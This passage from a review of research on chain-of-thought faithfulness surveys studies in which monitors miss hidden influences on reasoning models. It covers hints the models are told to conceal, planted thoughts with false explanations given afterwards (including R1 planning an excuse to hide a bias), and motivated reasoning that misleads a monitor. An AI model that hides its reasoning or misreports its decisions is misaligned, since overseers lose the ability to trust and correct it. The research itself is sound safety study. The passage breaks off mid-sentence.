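Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, gave seven reasoning models everyday tasks such as choosing a flight, then added a detail that should not have mattered. In one version, the user mentioned in passing that an airline had been criticized for its labour practices. In the other, the user told the model to act on the detail and conceal doing so. A monitor built on GPT-5 then read each trace where the behaviour had shifted. The monitor was told which detail to look for, and its judgements matched those of human readers on 88.3% of a sample of 120 cases.

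| Task | Monitor finds a passing detail | Monitor finds an instruction to use the detail and hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two options | 16% | 62% |
| Rating essays, job candidates, patients or poems | 57% | 68% |
| Hard multiple-choice questions, where the example answers all sit in one position | 5% for six models, 75% for Grok 3 Mini | 60% |
| Choosing a software library for a coding task | 93% | 94% |

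Asking a model to keep a secret thus tended to make its traces more revealing, because the model wrote about the request. When a detail appeared without comment, it often changed the model's choice but went unmentioned in the trace. The models disclosed such details much more often when the task involved software libraries than when it involved flights, and nobody has explained why.

An instruction meant to reduce bias made the omissions more common. When the researchers told the models to base their choices on practical factors such as price and timing, the models switched almost as often as before, but the monitor found the influence in only 5% of cases, down from 16%. In some of the missed cases across the study, the model had discussed the detail and explicitly set it aside. Such a trace would mislead a reader more than one that never mentioned the detail, because she would think the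 model had considered the influence and resisted it.

To test whether omissions depend on how easily a model can absorb the influence, Duzan and Cooper Stickland broke the detail into a chain of facts scattered through the prompt. One company operates the airline under licence, a second company does the first one's ground handling, and the authorities have fined the second for withholding overtime pay. Most of the models needed to reason in writing to connect a chain of six links, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed 15. On the choices that the researchers could rewrite in this way, the monitor's success rose from 12% to 51%. So the second objection explains a good part of the omissions, but the monitor still missed about half of the shifts even when the model had to work the influence out in its trace. (For the Claude models, the monitor could read only a summary of the trace, so some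 of their omissions may be the summary's.)

How information reaches a model also makes a difference. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models questions on which people disagree, such as whether a county should resettle Afghan refugees, together with evidence of the user's own views. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails and browsing history, and it came either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call. Among the answers that followed the user's views, the researchers counted how many had traces that stated a decision to tailor the answer.

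On all 15 models, traces stated this decision less often when the evidence came through a tool, and less often when it was raw material. The message and the tool result had identical wording, yet the gap in how often traces stated the decision ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Instructing the models to say where their information came from did not reliably help. It narrowed the gap in unreported tailoring on seven models and widened it on four. On some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the traces became less open about the user's message.

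Gema and colleagues also had a second judge score every trace. Its rates were higher than the first judge's for all 15 models, but it found the same differences between messages and tools and between summaries and raw material. Comparisons within a study therefore seem to depend less on the choice of judge than the rates themselves do.

### Contradictory answers without a hint

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested whether these omissions also appear when experimenters don't try to induce them. They wrote 4,834 pairs of ordinary factual questions in which the second question reverses the first, so that one answer must be "yes" and the other "no".

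For example, researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered "no" in 198 of 200 attempts, and in the trace that the researchers reproduce, it gives the good reason that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. For the same reason, it should have answered "yes" when asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, but it answered "no" in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these traces, it argues that "south of" means little for places on different continents. In other pairs of questions, models gave the same film a different release date when the question was reversed.

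The researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its errors matched its overall bias on that group of questions. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49% of the pairs, R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on 0.04%, or two pairs. These are shares of all the pairs, whereas the hint studies count only cases where an influence has already changed the answer. Claude's 0.04% therefore does not conflict with the 25% that Anthropic found, because a model may rarely have a hidden bias that decides its answer but still fail to mention most of the influences that do change its answers.

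This is also the best evidence here of addition, since the remark about continents does not seem to have affected the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not settled the direction of causation. Changing the order of a question may change which facts the model recalls, in which case a wrong date in the trace could have caused the wrong answer, and the trace would be an accurate record of reasoning from bad information. But the errors lean consistently one way, and the researchers could partly detect that lean in the model's internal states before it wrote any reasoning. This makes a hidden lean more likely than a failure of recall, though not for every pair.

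### Right decisions with false accounts

In most of these experiments, the unreported influence should not have affected the decision. Examples include a leaked answer key and a habit of saying "no". The user would object to such a decision even if the trace described it truthfully. With the refund agent that pays because the receipt is valid but writes about loyalty, only the report is at fault. There is much less evidence for cases of that kind.

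In some of the hint cases, the decision may be sound even though the trace misreports it. A professor's opinion is evidence about a science question, so a model that takes her word for C has a reason for its answer, even though C is wrong. If the model would have ignored the same opinion from a passer-by, its decision is sound in the sense used here, and the fault is that the trace presents the professor's answer as the model's own work. Young found that stolen answers and professors' opinions influenced the models most, and the order of the options least, roughly as one would expect if the models were weighing the hints as evidence. But he did not vary the professor's credibility, and a model that copies any letter it finds next to the word "answer" might switch its answers in much the same way.

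Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers, who gave 445 logic puzzles to R1 and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model that relies on a good hint but writes out its solution as if it had worked alone has decided well but misreported how it decided. However, the difference may arise because a hint that contradicts the model's working needs some comment, while one that agrees with it does not. Leaving out a helpful hint is a misreport only if the hint affected the answer.

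Some cases come from mathematics and involve no hint. Arcuschin and colleagues found models that reached correct answers to hard problems through a step that the same model, when asked separately, classed as illogical. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* describes traces containing an error that the model later corrects without saying so. If the model calculated correctly inside its network and only wrote the calculation down wrongly, this is a clear case of a sound decision with a false report. But the paper also mentions models that reach the right answer from memory despite flawed steps, and a remembered answer may not depend on the numbers in the problem. A tester could distinguish the two by changing one of those numbers, because a model that had done the calculation would give a new answer, while one that had remembered the old answer would probably repeat it.

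## Can a trace drive a decision by the wrong route?

The refund agent with the stock phrase is an invented case. To identify a real one, an experimenter has to show that the trace affected the decision and that the decision would have been the same even if the reasons in the trace had no longer supported it. Three studies from 2026 describe possible cases, but none establishes both points beyond doubt.

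### Correct working with a wrong last line

Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, tested something close to that agent's final step, which copies the answer from the trace. He gave open-weight models grade-school maths problems, each with a finished trace, and asked for the answer. The working in the trace was correct, but he replaced its last line with a wrong answer. For example, the working might show that six boxes of four pens make 24 pens, but the trace ends "The answer is 27." A model that relies on the last line rather than the working will answer 27 instead of 24.

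| Model | Parameters | Follows the wrong last line |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 3 billion | 63% |
| Phi-3-mini | 4 billion | 47% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 7 billion | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 7 billion | 98% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 48% |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 14 billion | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 32 billion | 1% |

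The rows are not strictly comparable, because some models saw a more forceful version of the wrong line. Qwen 2.5-7B followed the forceful version 100% of the time but the plainer one only 59% of the time. The 100% includes answers that put a stray minus sign in front of the planted number. Excluding those answers, the figure is 30%, although the model never gave the right answer.

Inability to use the working doesn't fully explain why the small models followed the last line. When Garcia removed that line, Qwen 2.5-3B got 58% of the problems right, against 6% when it saw only the question. When he put a forceful wrong line in its place, the model followed it 87% of the time, including on many problems it could have answered from the working.

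Garcia also combined correct and corrupted working with correct and wrong last lines. Qwen 2.5-3B was right 95% of the time with corrupted working and a correct last line, 40% with correct working and a wrong last line, and 2% when both were wrong. The last line therefore affected the model's answers more than the working did, but the working also had an effect.

The trace appears to have caused this decision, but not through its reasoning. The model repeated the line planted in the trace, even though everything above it supported a different number. A monitor who read the working and expected the model to act on it would have predicted the wrong answer.

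One could object that the last line is itself a reason. A text stating that the answer is 27 is some evidence that it is 27, and a model might defer to it as it might defer to a professor. Its decision would then rest on a bad reason but be properly formed. When Garcia moved the wrong answer from the end of the trace to a header above the question, the rate at which Qwen 2.5-7B followed it fell from 59% to 2%. This counts against the objection, because a model that trusted the statement as testimony should presumably have trusted it in either place. But a conclusion at the end of some working may deserve more trust than an unexplained note at the top, so the result doesn't settle the matter. Training to follow instructions is not the main reason the model follows the last line, because the version of Qwen 2.5-7B without that training followed the wrong line more often, 90% of the time. Garcia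 leaves open whether the models were completing a familiar format or giving extra weight to the most recent text.

A decision need not be deviant even if the model simply copies its answer from the last line of its trace. The model normally writes that line itself, and if the working determines the line, the copied answer still depends on the working. Garcia found signs that this happens. He had Qwen 2.5-3B write its own traces, stopped it after each step and asked for the answer. It was right 2% of the time after one step, 14% after two, 27% after three and 56% once it had finished, so it had not settled on the answer early and then added steps to fit. The experiment reproduces the refund agent's copying but not its stock phrase. Copying does harm only when something other than the working determines the last line.

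In the main experiment, the models were also reading traces they had not written. To check whether this mattered, Garcia took 147 traces in which Qwen 2.5-3B had reached the right answer by itself and changed only the last line, making it wrong. The model followed the wrong line in 69% of them, about as often as with the prewritten traces. But it was still reading the whole altered trace as input rather than generating it.

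The effect may therefore be confined to small models that read a finished trace. Qwen 2.5-32B followed the wrong line in one case out of 100 and gave the right answer in 94. Size doesn't fully explain the effect, though, since that rate ranges from 6% to 48% across the three 14-billion-parameter models.

### What the answer line does to corruption tests

Garcia's main concern was the corruption test, a common way of testing traces that Lanham and colleagues applied to chains of thought in 2023. An experimenter introduces errors into part of a trace and measures how much the model's accuracy falls. A large fall is supposed to show that the model used this part of the reasoning to reach its answer.

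Garcia ran such a test on Qwen 2.5-3B, with traces that ended in an explicit answer line. The model was right 97% of the time with intact traces. Corrupting the first or middle third made no real difference, but corrupting the last third lowered accuracy to 21%. Most of that fall came from corrupting the answer line. When Garcia removed the line and left all the working in place, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 points, from 96% to 92%, and the largest fall, of 6 points, came from corrupting the middle. Without this second test, a tester would naturally conclude that the last steps of the reasoning mattered most.

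A fall in accuracy thus shows that the trace influenced the answer, but not that the reasoning did, because a model that merely copies its answer from the trace will also lose accuracy. If accuracy holds up when the early steps are corrupted, the model may still have needed those steps to write the original trace, and ignored them later because it could copy the intact answer line. The result therefore doesn't show that the steps were unnecessary.

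Removing the answer line cut Qwen 2.5-7B's accuracy from 61% to 27% even on uncorrupted traces, which makes the two versions of the test hard to compare. Garcia therefore looked at the 76 problems that this model solved both with and without the line. Corrupting the last third of the trace lowered accuracy on those problems by 97 percentage points when the line was present and by 11 when it was not. He recommends that testers first check that the model cannot answer from the question alone, record where in the trace the answer appears, and then corrupt each part of the trace separately.

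### Right answers from broken working

Garcia's models got wrong answers from correct working. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, studied right answers that came with incorrect working. They trained very small models, with 124 million parameters, on artificial word problems, such as how many organs there are in a salt marsh given the number of manatees and the organs in each. Because a program generated the problems, another program could check every line of a trace for whether it used the right quantities and did the sum correctly. (All sums wrap around at 23, so 21 plus 18 makes 16.)

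The training problems needed up to 15 operations. On new problems of 15 operations, only 0.5% of the correct answers had an invalid trace. On problems of 23 operations, the models' accuracy fell to 58%, and 31.6% of the correct answers had an invalid trace. About half of these invalid traces contained no mistake in form or arithmetic, so a reader could find the fault only by checking the steps against the problem and noticing that one used the wrong quantity.

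Most of these answers seem to be right by numerical coincidence rather than reached by the wrong route. In 377 traces, the only fault was a step that used the wrong inputs. In 234 of them, the wrong input had the same value as the right one or led to the same result. In another 119, a later multiplication by zero removed the error. One trace, for instance, added 7 to the number of an owl's cells when the problem specified the owl's organs, but both numbers were zero. The model's answer may still have depended on its working in the proper way, in which case the reasoning was bad but happened to give the right result.

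The researchers also trained models on swapped traces, each taken from an unrelated problem. These models never wrote a valid trace, yet they solved 82% of new problems of the lengths seen in training. One problem described a newt nook with 13 Gila monsters and four more skinks than Gila monsters. The model wrote three lines about canned peas and canned broth, set every quantity in them to zero, and then gave the correct total of 7 (13 + 17 = 30, which is 7 modulo 23).

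This striking result is poor evidence of deviant formation. A model trained to answer with no trace scored 88%, so the swapped traces probably contributed nothing and the answers came straight from the question. A trace that plays no part in a decision cannot drive it by the wrong route. The lines about canned peas would be a misreport if read as an account of the answer. The swapped models also did poorly on long problems. At 15 operations they were right 20% of the time, not far above the roughly 15% that a model could score by always answering zero.

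Partly scrambled traces are a better candidate, because they improved accuracy even though nobody could have followed how they began. When the researchers shuffled the words in the first 30% of the sentences of each training trace, the models learned to write a jumble followed by orderly lines. On problems of 15 operations they were right 75% of the time, compared with 25% for the model without a trace. But the orderly lines may explain most of this improvement, perhaps with the help of numbers that survived in the jumble, since models trained on wholly scrambled traces were right only 5% of the time. And a model that gets 75% of new problems right must be responding to the facts of each problem. If the jumble influenced the answers, it did so in a way that largely tracked the facts supporting them, unlike the refund agent's stock phrase.

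A less dramatic result is closer to the stock phrase. Every training problem asked for the last quantity in its chain of calculations, so a model could seem to be working out what the question required when it was only calculating to the end of the chain. The researchers kept the text of some problems but changed the question to ask about a different quantity, which was not necessarily the last. Some traces still continued toward the old target. At 20 operations, the share of correctly answered problems with unneeded steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and in problems with more irrelevant facts it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. The habit fitted every training case and became visible only when the question changed, much as the agent's habit became visible only when the shop held a sale. It was a weak habit, however, since more than 90% of the traces contained no unneeded steps, and the extra steps did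 not make these answers wrong.

Puduppully and colleagues warn against treating any of these results as evidence about hidden reasoning. A model may reason usefully internally and still write an invalid trace, and the researchers did not measure whether the traces recorded the computation that produced the answers. They claim that a correct answer does not guarantee a valid trace, and that it is weaker evidence of one on problems harder than those in training.

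### A thought planted in the trace

In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked reasoning models for 50 lists, each with one item that the models almost always include, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. While the model was still writing its trace, they inserted a first-person thought and let it continue from there. The plausible version of the thought was to avoid Einstein because pseudoscientific groups have co-opted his name. The extreme version was to avoid him because he is human and the model hates humans. They later asked the model why it had not mentioned him.

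| Model | Names the item normally | Names it after an extreme thought | Names it after a plausible thought | Admits the extreme thought | Admits the plausible thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The planted thought changed the lists, so text in a model's trace can cause its decision. Whether the decision was deviant depends on whether the models weighed the thought, as Marti weighed her planted belief about hockey tickets, or the thought determined the answer without being weighed.

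In the extreme version, the trace gives hatred of humans as the reason to leave out Einstein, but that is equally a reason to leave out Marie Curie. Yet in a transcript that Hao and colleagues reproduce, R1 listed Curie, Bohr, Fermi, Feynman and Turing as its top five and gave Einstein an honourable mention. A model acting on the hatred would have listed nobody. The instruction to avoid Einstein seems to have moved R1, with the hatred attached as a supposed justification. The decision therefore did not rest on the hatred in the way the trace presents it. It may have been properly formed in relation to the instruction, since across the 50 questions the models dropped whichever item the thought named.

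The difference between the two versions is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. R1 dropped the item more often when the planted reason was absurd than when it was sensible, the opposite of what one would expect if it had been weighing the reasons. But the absurd thoughts were also more emphatic, with capital letters and "must" where the sensible ones had "should". Each thought combined an order with a reason, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Planting only the reason in some traces and only the order in others could show how much each contributed.

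### What the models said afterwards

When Hao and colleagues asked about the missing item, the models reported the influence of an extreme thought in only 1% to 18% of cases. They usually gave a respectable reason instead, such as that Einstein did his most important work too early in the century. The trace contained the real cause of the omission, but the later explanation replaced it with something that had played no part. If the reading above is right, a single run can contain both failures: a decision that did not follow from the reason in the trace, and then a false account of that decision. A monitor with access to the first trace would at least see the planted thought, while a user who saw only the two answers would not.

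The exact rates deserve some caution. Hao and colleagues counted an admission only if the model both gave the planted reason and presented it as its own. They asked the question in all 30,000 runs with a planted thought, apparently including those in which the item had stayed on the list, which would lower the rate for R1 in particular. The transcripts they reproduce also include an instruction that the model's thinking is private and that the user cannot see it without permission, which might lead a model to withhold the thought. This would explain why Qwen3-235B admitted 71% of the plausible thoughts but 18% of the extreme ones only if privacy matters more when the thought is embarrassing.

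The models also wrote a new trace before they answered the follow-up question, and sometimes that trace was candid. In one, R1 referred back to its resentment of humanity, wrote "I can't reveal that irrational bias", and planned an academic-sounding excuse. Its explanation to the user was false, but its trace accurately recorded the decision to conceal the bias. In another run, the model wrote in its trace that the omission was intentionally provocative and planned a tactful defence of it. A monitor who read only this trace could easily have missed that the model was hiding anything.

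### Larger and newer models

None of the three studies tested a leading closed model. Garcia tested models only up to 32 billion parameters, partly because the standing instructions in closed models often prevent an experimenter from supplying a conflicting trace. Hao and colleagues left closed models out because outsiders cannot access their reasoning text. Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating directly from their small models to frontier systems. The most capable models in the three studies are R1 and Qwen3-235B, both from 2025.

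Planted text can change the decisions of even large models. Garcia's wrong answer line had almost no effect on a model of 32 billion parameters, but a planted thought made a model of 235 billion drop the expected item more than 90% of the time. The difference may lie in the tasks. A capable model can check a wrong total against the working above it, but no calculation shows that Einstein belongs on a list of five. If that is the explanation, larger models should resist a planted line when they can check it and follow it when the question is a matter of choice. The developers of closed models could test this, since they can write into their own models' traces.

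## Is reasoning bent toward a wanted conclusion a misreport or a deviant formation?

Suppose training has left the refund agent with a tendency to approve claims. A customer has lost her receipt, and the shop gives refunds only with a valid receipt. The agent writes that her bank statement shows the purchase, that the rule exists to stop fraud, and that nobody suspects her of fraud, so refunding her respects the rule's purpose. It then approves the claim. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning, in which the reasoner has a conclusion in mind, plays up whatever supports it and plays down the rest.

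Perhaps the agent had decided to pay before it wrote anything, and would have paid even if it had written no reasoning. The bank statement and the purpose of the rule then played no part in the decision, and the trace is a misreport. But perhaps the agent needed an argument before it could set the rule aside, so it developed the thoughts that favored payment and dropped those that didn't. In that case the considerations in the trace did produce the decision, and the trace faithfully reports a badly formed decision.

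The agent decides deviantly, even though it would have refused if it had found no argument for paying, because it uses evidence in only one direction. If the bank statement had shown that the customer bought her coat too long ago for a refund, the agent would have written that bank dates are unreliable and looked for something else. Larry, too, would have gone to the barber's without wanting a haircut, but he did not come to like cream soda because it would get him there. The agent adopts its reasons because they lead to paying. Its decision depends on whether it can find an argument for paying, and hardly at all on whether the considerations, taken together, support paying. If it reads bank statements fairly when it does not favor either outcome, it is also like Ann, who broke a standard that she otherwise kept.

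### A model trained against its instructions

In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) deliberately produced motivated reasoning. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs of a chosen kind, to give Llama 3 8B Instruct one of five tendencies: to comply with harmful requests, to recommend the safer or the riskier of two options, or to recommend the sooner or the later of two payoffs. In each of ten rounds, the model wrote 16 responses to every training prompt, and training pushed it toward the best-scoring response and away from the worst. Howe and Carroll then gave each trained model instructions to behave the opposite way, written as a list of principles called a "constitution".

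As training went on, the models followed the constitution less and argued more for disobeying it. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, acting as judge, rated each trace from 1 (fully genuine reasoning) to 5 (fully motivated), and the ratings rose in all five settings. One trace argued that a racist essay would be good for society because the anger it caused would raise awareness. One of the researchers rated 50 traces by hand, matching the judge's score exactly on 27 and coming within one point on 46. Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, on about 60 test questions, so the direction of the change is more informative than the exact share of motivated traces in any round.

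They also tested a small monitor, an untrained copy of the same Llama model. It judged the model's answer against the constitution, first without the trace and then with it. In a growing number of cases, the monitor correctly flagged a violation from the answer alone, then approved the same answer after reading the trace. The count covers only judgements that went from right to wrong, so it does not show whether traces made the monitor worse overall. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the monitor, the trace misled it in at most 2 of 60 cases, and further training did not raise the number. In one of these cases, the constitution called for the greatest long-term benefit, and the model chose the immediate payoff on the ground that "I may not even need it in a year".

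Howe and Carroll treat motivated reasoning as independent of faithfulness, since a model could reason in a distorted way and report that reasoning truly. This is right in principle, but their experiment doesn't show that these traces were true reports. They believe the questions could be answered without a trace, and in four of the five settings the model was asked which response it thought correct before it went through the principles. The trained tendency may have settled the answer at once, in which case the principles had no effect on it. Motivated reasoning usually increased without that opening question too, though less smoothly. Classifying these cases would require finding out when the model settled on its answer.

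### Reading an answer before the model gives it

Researchers often use probes for this purpose. As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A probe is a small separate program trained on many examples to predict something from those numbers, such as the answer the model will eventually give.

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, built a simple one. They recorded a model's activations at the last token before its trace, averaged them separately for the questions that it went on to answer "yes" and "no", and took the difference:

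*w* = *μ*(yes) − *μ*(no)

The probe scores a new question with activations *x* by computing cos(*x*, *w*), which is higher the more closely *x* points in the direction of *w*. A useless probe would score a "yes" question above a "no" question half the time. Across five small models, these probes did so at least 98% of the time for questions about anachronisms and social conduct, but only 69% to 88% of the time for logical deduction, where written reasoning helped the models most.

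Cox and colleagues then added multiples of *w* to the activations while the models wrote. This often flipped the answer, more often than adding a random vector of the same size did. Some of the flipped traces invented a premise, such as that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, and reasoned correctly from it. Others stated true premises and drew a conclusion that did not follow. An invented premise may have helped the model reach its answer, as a bent argument would, while a conclusion that doesn't follow from its premises looks more like an answer the model already had. The experiment can't confirm either reading, because the added vector acted on both the answer and every token of the trace.

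In *Catching rationalization in the act* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin applied probes to the hint experiment. They called a run "motivated" if the hint had switched the model to the hinted answer, and kept only runs whose traces did not mention the hint. Probes applied before the model had written anything predicted motivated runs about as well as GPT-5-nano did after reading the whole trace, and probes applied at the end did better. So the activations contain some early sign that a hint will sway the model. That sign may be a settled answer, or it may be uncertainty about the question, which would leave the model open to persuasion by its own reasoning.

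*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with two other ways of predicting a model's final answer from part of its trace. One was to cut the trace short and make the model answer at once, and the other was to ask a monitor whether the text so far had reached an answer. On MMLU, which has mostly general-knowledge questions, the probes and forced answers were accurate from the start, long before the monitor was. On one question about the meaning of "New World Order", DeepSeek's R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through the four options three times, while the probe gave R1's final answer a probability above 90% throughout. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together for R1, which suggests that it was working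 out the answer as it wrote. The three methods matched less closely there for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B.

### A readable answer need not be final

A probe picks up any information in the activations that correlates with the eventual answer, even if the model doesn't use it. Mirtaheri and Belkin could often recover the hinted option from the activations at the end of a trace even when the model had rejected the hint.

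A probe can also detect the word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, had Qwen3.5-4B solve puzzles with several candidate answers, and applied probes just before it first named a wrong candidate. The probes identified that candidate 97% of the time but the final answer only 22% of the time, against 19% by chance. They identified the final answer 86% of the time one token before the model wrote it in its conclusion, and no better than chance sixteen tokens before. But with a different probe, and with Qwen3-8B answering MMLU questions, the final answer was much easier to identify than the next candidate.

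The answer a model would give if asked partway through its reasoning may still change. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) therefore counts a model as committed only once it gives the correct answer when asked directly, at that point and at every later point checked. R1 would have failed this test on a question about Python 3. The probe put R1 at 90% for an answer based on Python 2 until the 38th step, when R1 noticed the difference between the versions and changed its answer.

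Cox and colleagues also found that models can have an answer without being committed to it. Removing the trace changed at most 20% of the answers in 18 of their 20 combinations of model and task. The models didn't need a trace to answer questions about anachronisms, and those answers were among the easiest to read in advance. Yet when the researchers replaced the trace with one containing a misleading mistake, every model changed more than half of those answers.

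*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) reports that a model leaned toward an answer without being given a hint. Jo asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The car has to be there, so the answer is to drive, but the model recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs. In one trace it came close to seeing this, writing "if the car is already parked near the car wash, maybe...", but didn't pursue the thought. Jo then used an "activation oracle", a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation, the oracle's answer was "walk" in 10 of 16 runs that ended in walking and in 5 of 6 that ended in driving, compared with 17% of the time on unrelated text. If these readings are accurate, the model leaned toward walking even in most of the runs where it eventually got the answer right. The evidence is thin, because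 it comes from one question, one small model and only 22 runs with oracle readings.

### What a model writes after settling

A stricter way to find when a model made a decision is to cut the trace after every sentence and see when the answer stops changing, which is also the test used in the functional definition of a decision. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) did this with three reasoning models. Typically one sentence, which they call the commitment boundary, raised the model's confidence far more than any other. It came 13% to 23% of the way through the traces of Google's Gemma 4 26B, and 43% to 68% of the way through those of gpt-oss-20b. Before the boundary, gpt-oss-20b often favoured a different answer to a maths problem, giving it an average probability of 69%, and then switched.

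Scalena and colleagues also altered 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on competition maths. The model kept its answer in 61% of runs when the altered numbers came before the boundary and in 95% when they came after it. With half the numbers altered, the figures were 27% and 72%, so altering the later numbers could still change the answer. The study excluded questions that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, so it provides little evidence about answers that a model settles on before it starts to write.

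Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tracked nine models on seven benchmarks with the "logit lens", which turns a layer's activations into probabilities for the next word. At each step, they checked whether the model internally favoured the correct answer and whether the text had stated it yet. The two agreed on only 61.9% of steps. Of the mismatches, 58.0% were steps where the internal signal barely moved while the model kept writing, typically after it had settled on the answer. When the researchers replaced the text of such a step with text from a trace on another problem, accuracy fell by 0.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from no change. The same replacement at a neighbouring or random step lowered accuracy by about 2 percentage points.

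Two percentage points is also a small effect, partly because many of the comparison steps, like the idle ones, came after the model had settled on an answer. On one benchmark of logic puzzles, replacing a supposedly idle step lowered accuracy by almost nine points. A more important limit for motivated reasoning is that Li and colleagues tracked only the probability of the correct answer. Their method would miss a model that settled early on a wrong answer, as the biased models in Howe and Carroll's experiment may have done.

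### How far timing decides the classification

If a model settled on its answer before writing the trace, the trace did not produce the decision. It may still be a faithful report, as when the refund agent decides a claim on seeing a valid receipt and only then writes about the receipt. To show a misreport, a tester also has to find that the considerations named in the trace played no part in the decision.

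If the model settled on its answer late, the text probably helped produce that answer, but the timing doesn't show whether the model chose its steps because of the conclusion they led to. *Thought Branches* (2025) provides the best evidence of such selection, in a test of the idea of nudged reasoning. The researchers took traces in which a model had followed a hint without mentioning it, and copied longer and longer portions of them into a prompt that had the same question but no hint. Across 40 problems, the model usually gave the hinted answer gradually more often as more text was copied. Since the new prompt contained no hint, the copied text itself must have influenced the answer. Models also wrote "Wait", a common sign of a change of mind, 30% less often when they had seen a hint. The hint seems to have worked by influencing many small choices, including when to stop and reconsider.

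Putting these findings together gives four kinds of case:

| How the model reached its answer | Report | Formation |
|---|---|---|
| It settled before the trace, on considerations that the trace leaves out | Misreport | Depends on how it settled |
| It settled before the trace, on the considerations that the trace names | Faithful | Depends on how it settled |
| It needed the trace, and a trained leaning selected the steps | Faithful | Deviant |
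| It needed the trace, and an unmentioned hint selected the steps | Misreport | Deviant in relation to the stated reasons |

The last two rows differ because a hint, unlike a leaning, is a consideration. A bare tendency to approve claims affects how the agent handles its reasons, which a faithful report need not describe. But the thieving agent's aim is one of its reasons, so a trace that omits the aim is a misreport. Howe and Carroll's models are hard to classify this way. A model trained to recommend the sooner payoff may simply produce that answer, or it may have come to treat "sooner" as a reason. Most of their cases probably belong in the first row, because the models did not need a trace to answer the questions, but nobody has established when the models made their decisions.

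Some cases will not fit any single row. Suppose the refund agent would approve a certain claim 70% of the time without a trace and 95% of the time after writing one that argues for approval. The agent's existing lean toward approval explains most of the approvals, and the argument explains the rest. A trace that presents the argument as the whole basis for the decision exaggerates its role, and the part of the decision that did depend on the argument was still badly formed. Arcuschin and colleagues may have found mixed cases like this, since the lean toward "no" that they could partly detect before the trace did not always produce the same answer.

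### What a monitor would get wrong

Suppose a monitor reads the agent's argument about the bank statement and sees that it is mistaken, because the shop's rule requires a receipt regardless of the rule's purpose. If the agent had decided to pay before writing the argument, pointing out the mistake would change nothing, because the decision was never based on the argument. The monitor would do better to ignore the argument and compare the payment with the rule. In the cases where reading a trace led Howe and Carroll's small monitor to abandon a correct verdict, ignoring the trace would have been enough to prevent the error.

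If the agent needed the argument, the mistake is worth finding, because without it the agent might have refused this claim. But the agent still leans toward paying, so the monitor can't conclude that it will refuse the next customer who has neither a receipt nor a bank statement. The agent may find another argument, perhaps that the customer seems honest.

The post *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that nudged reasoning may lead to some harmful behaviour but would not allow a model to carry out a complex scheme. This is plausible when the model has to work out its plan in writing, since a monitor could read it. The argument is less reassuring about a single bad refund or piece of bad advice, which a model can justify in a few plausible lines.

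## How can a tester tell the two failures apart?

Suppose a refund agent pays a customer of nine years, and its trace reads "The receipt is valid. Claim approved." The agent may have weighed the receipt, or it may have weighed her nine years as a customer and cited the receipt because the shop's rule requires one. Or either fact may have triggered the agent's stock phrase without being weighed. These four histories cover every combination of faithful report or misreport with sound or deviant formation. All four produce the same trace and the same payment, so a tester has to change something and run the agent again to tell them apart.

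### Three things to change

She can change a fact in the prompt, the content of a reason in the trace, or only the trace's wording or layout.

A tester can change a fact in the prompt in two ways. Deleting the fact shows whether the decision depended on it at all. But if she deletes the receipt, both the agent that weighed it and the agent in which the thought of a receipt triggers the stock phrase will refuse. To tell these two apart, she has to leave the fact in place but make it no longer support a refund, as the shop did when it stopped refunds on sale goods. If the agent relied on the customer's nine years instead, the tester can add that the customer spent them making false claims.

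To change a reason in the trace, she stops the agent after its first sentence, replaces "The receipt is valid" with "The receipt is invalid", and lets the agent carry on. *Project Ariadne* (2026), a framework for auditing AI agents, writes this as do(*s*ₖ = *s*′ₖ), meaning that the tester sets step *k* of the trace to new content. The answer is then

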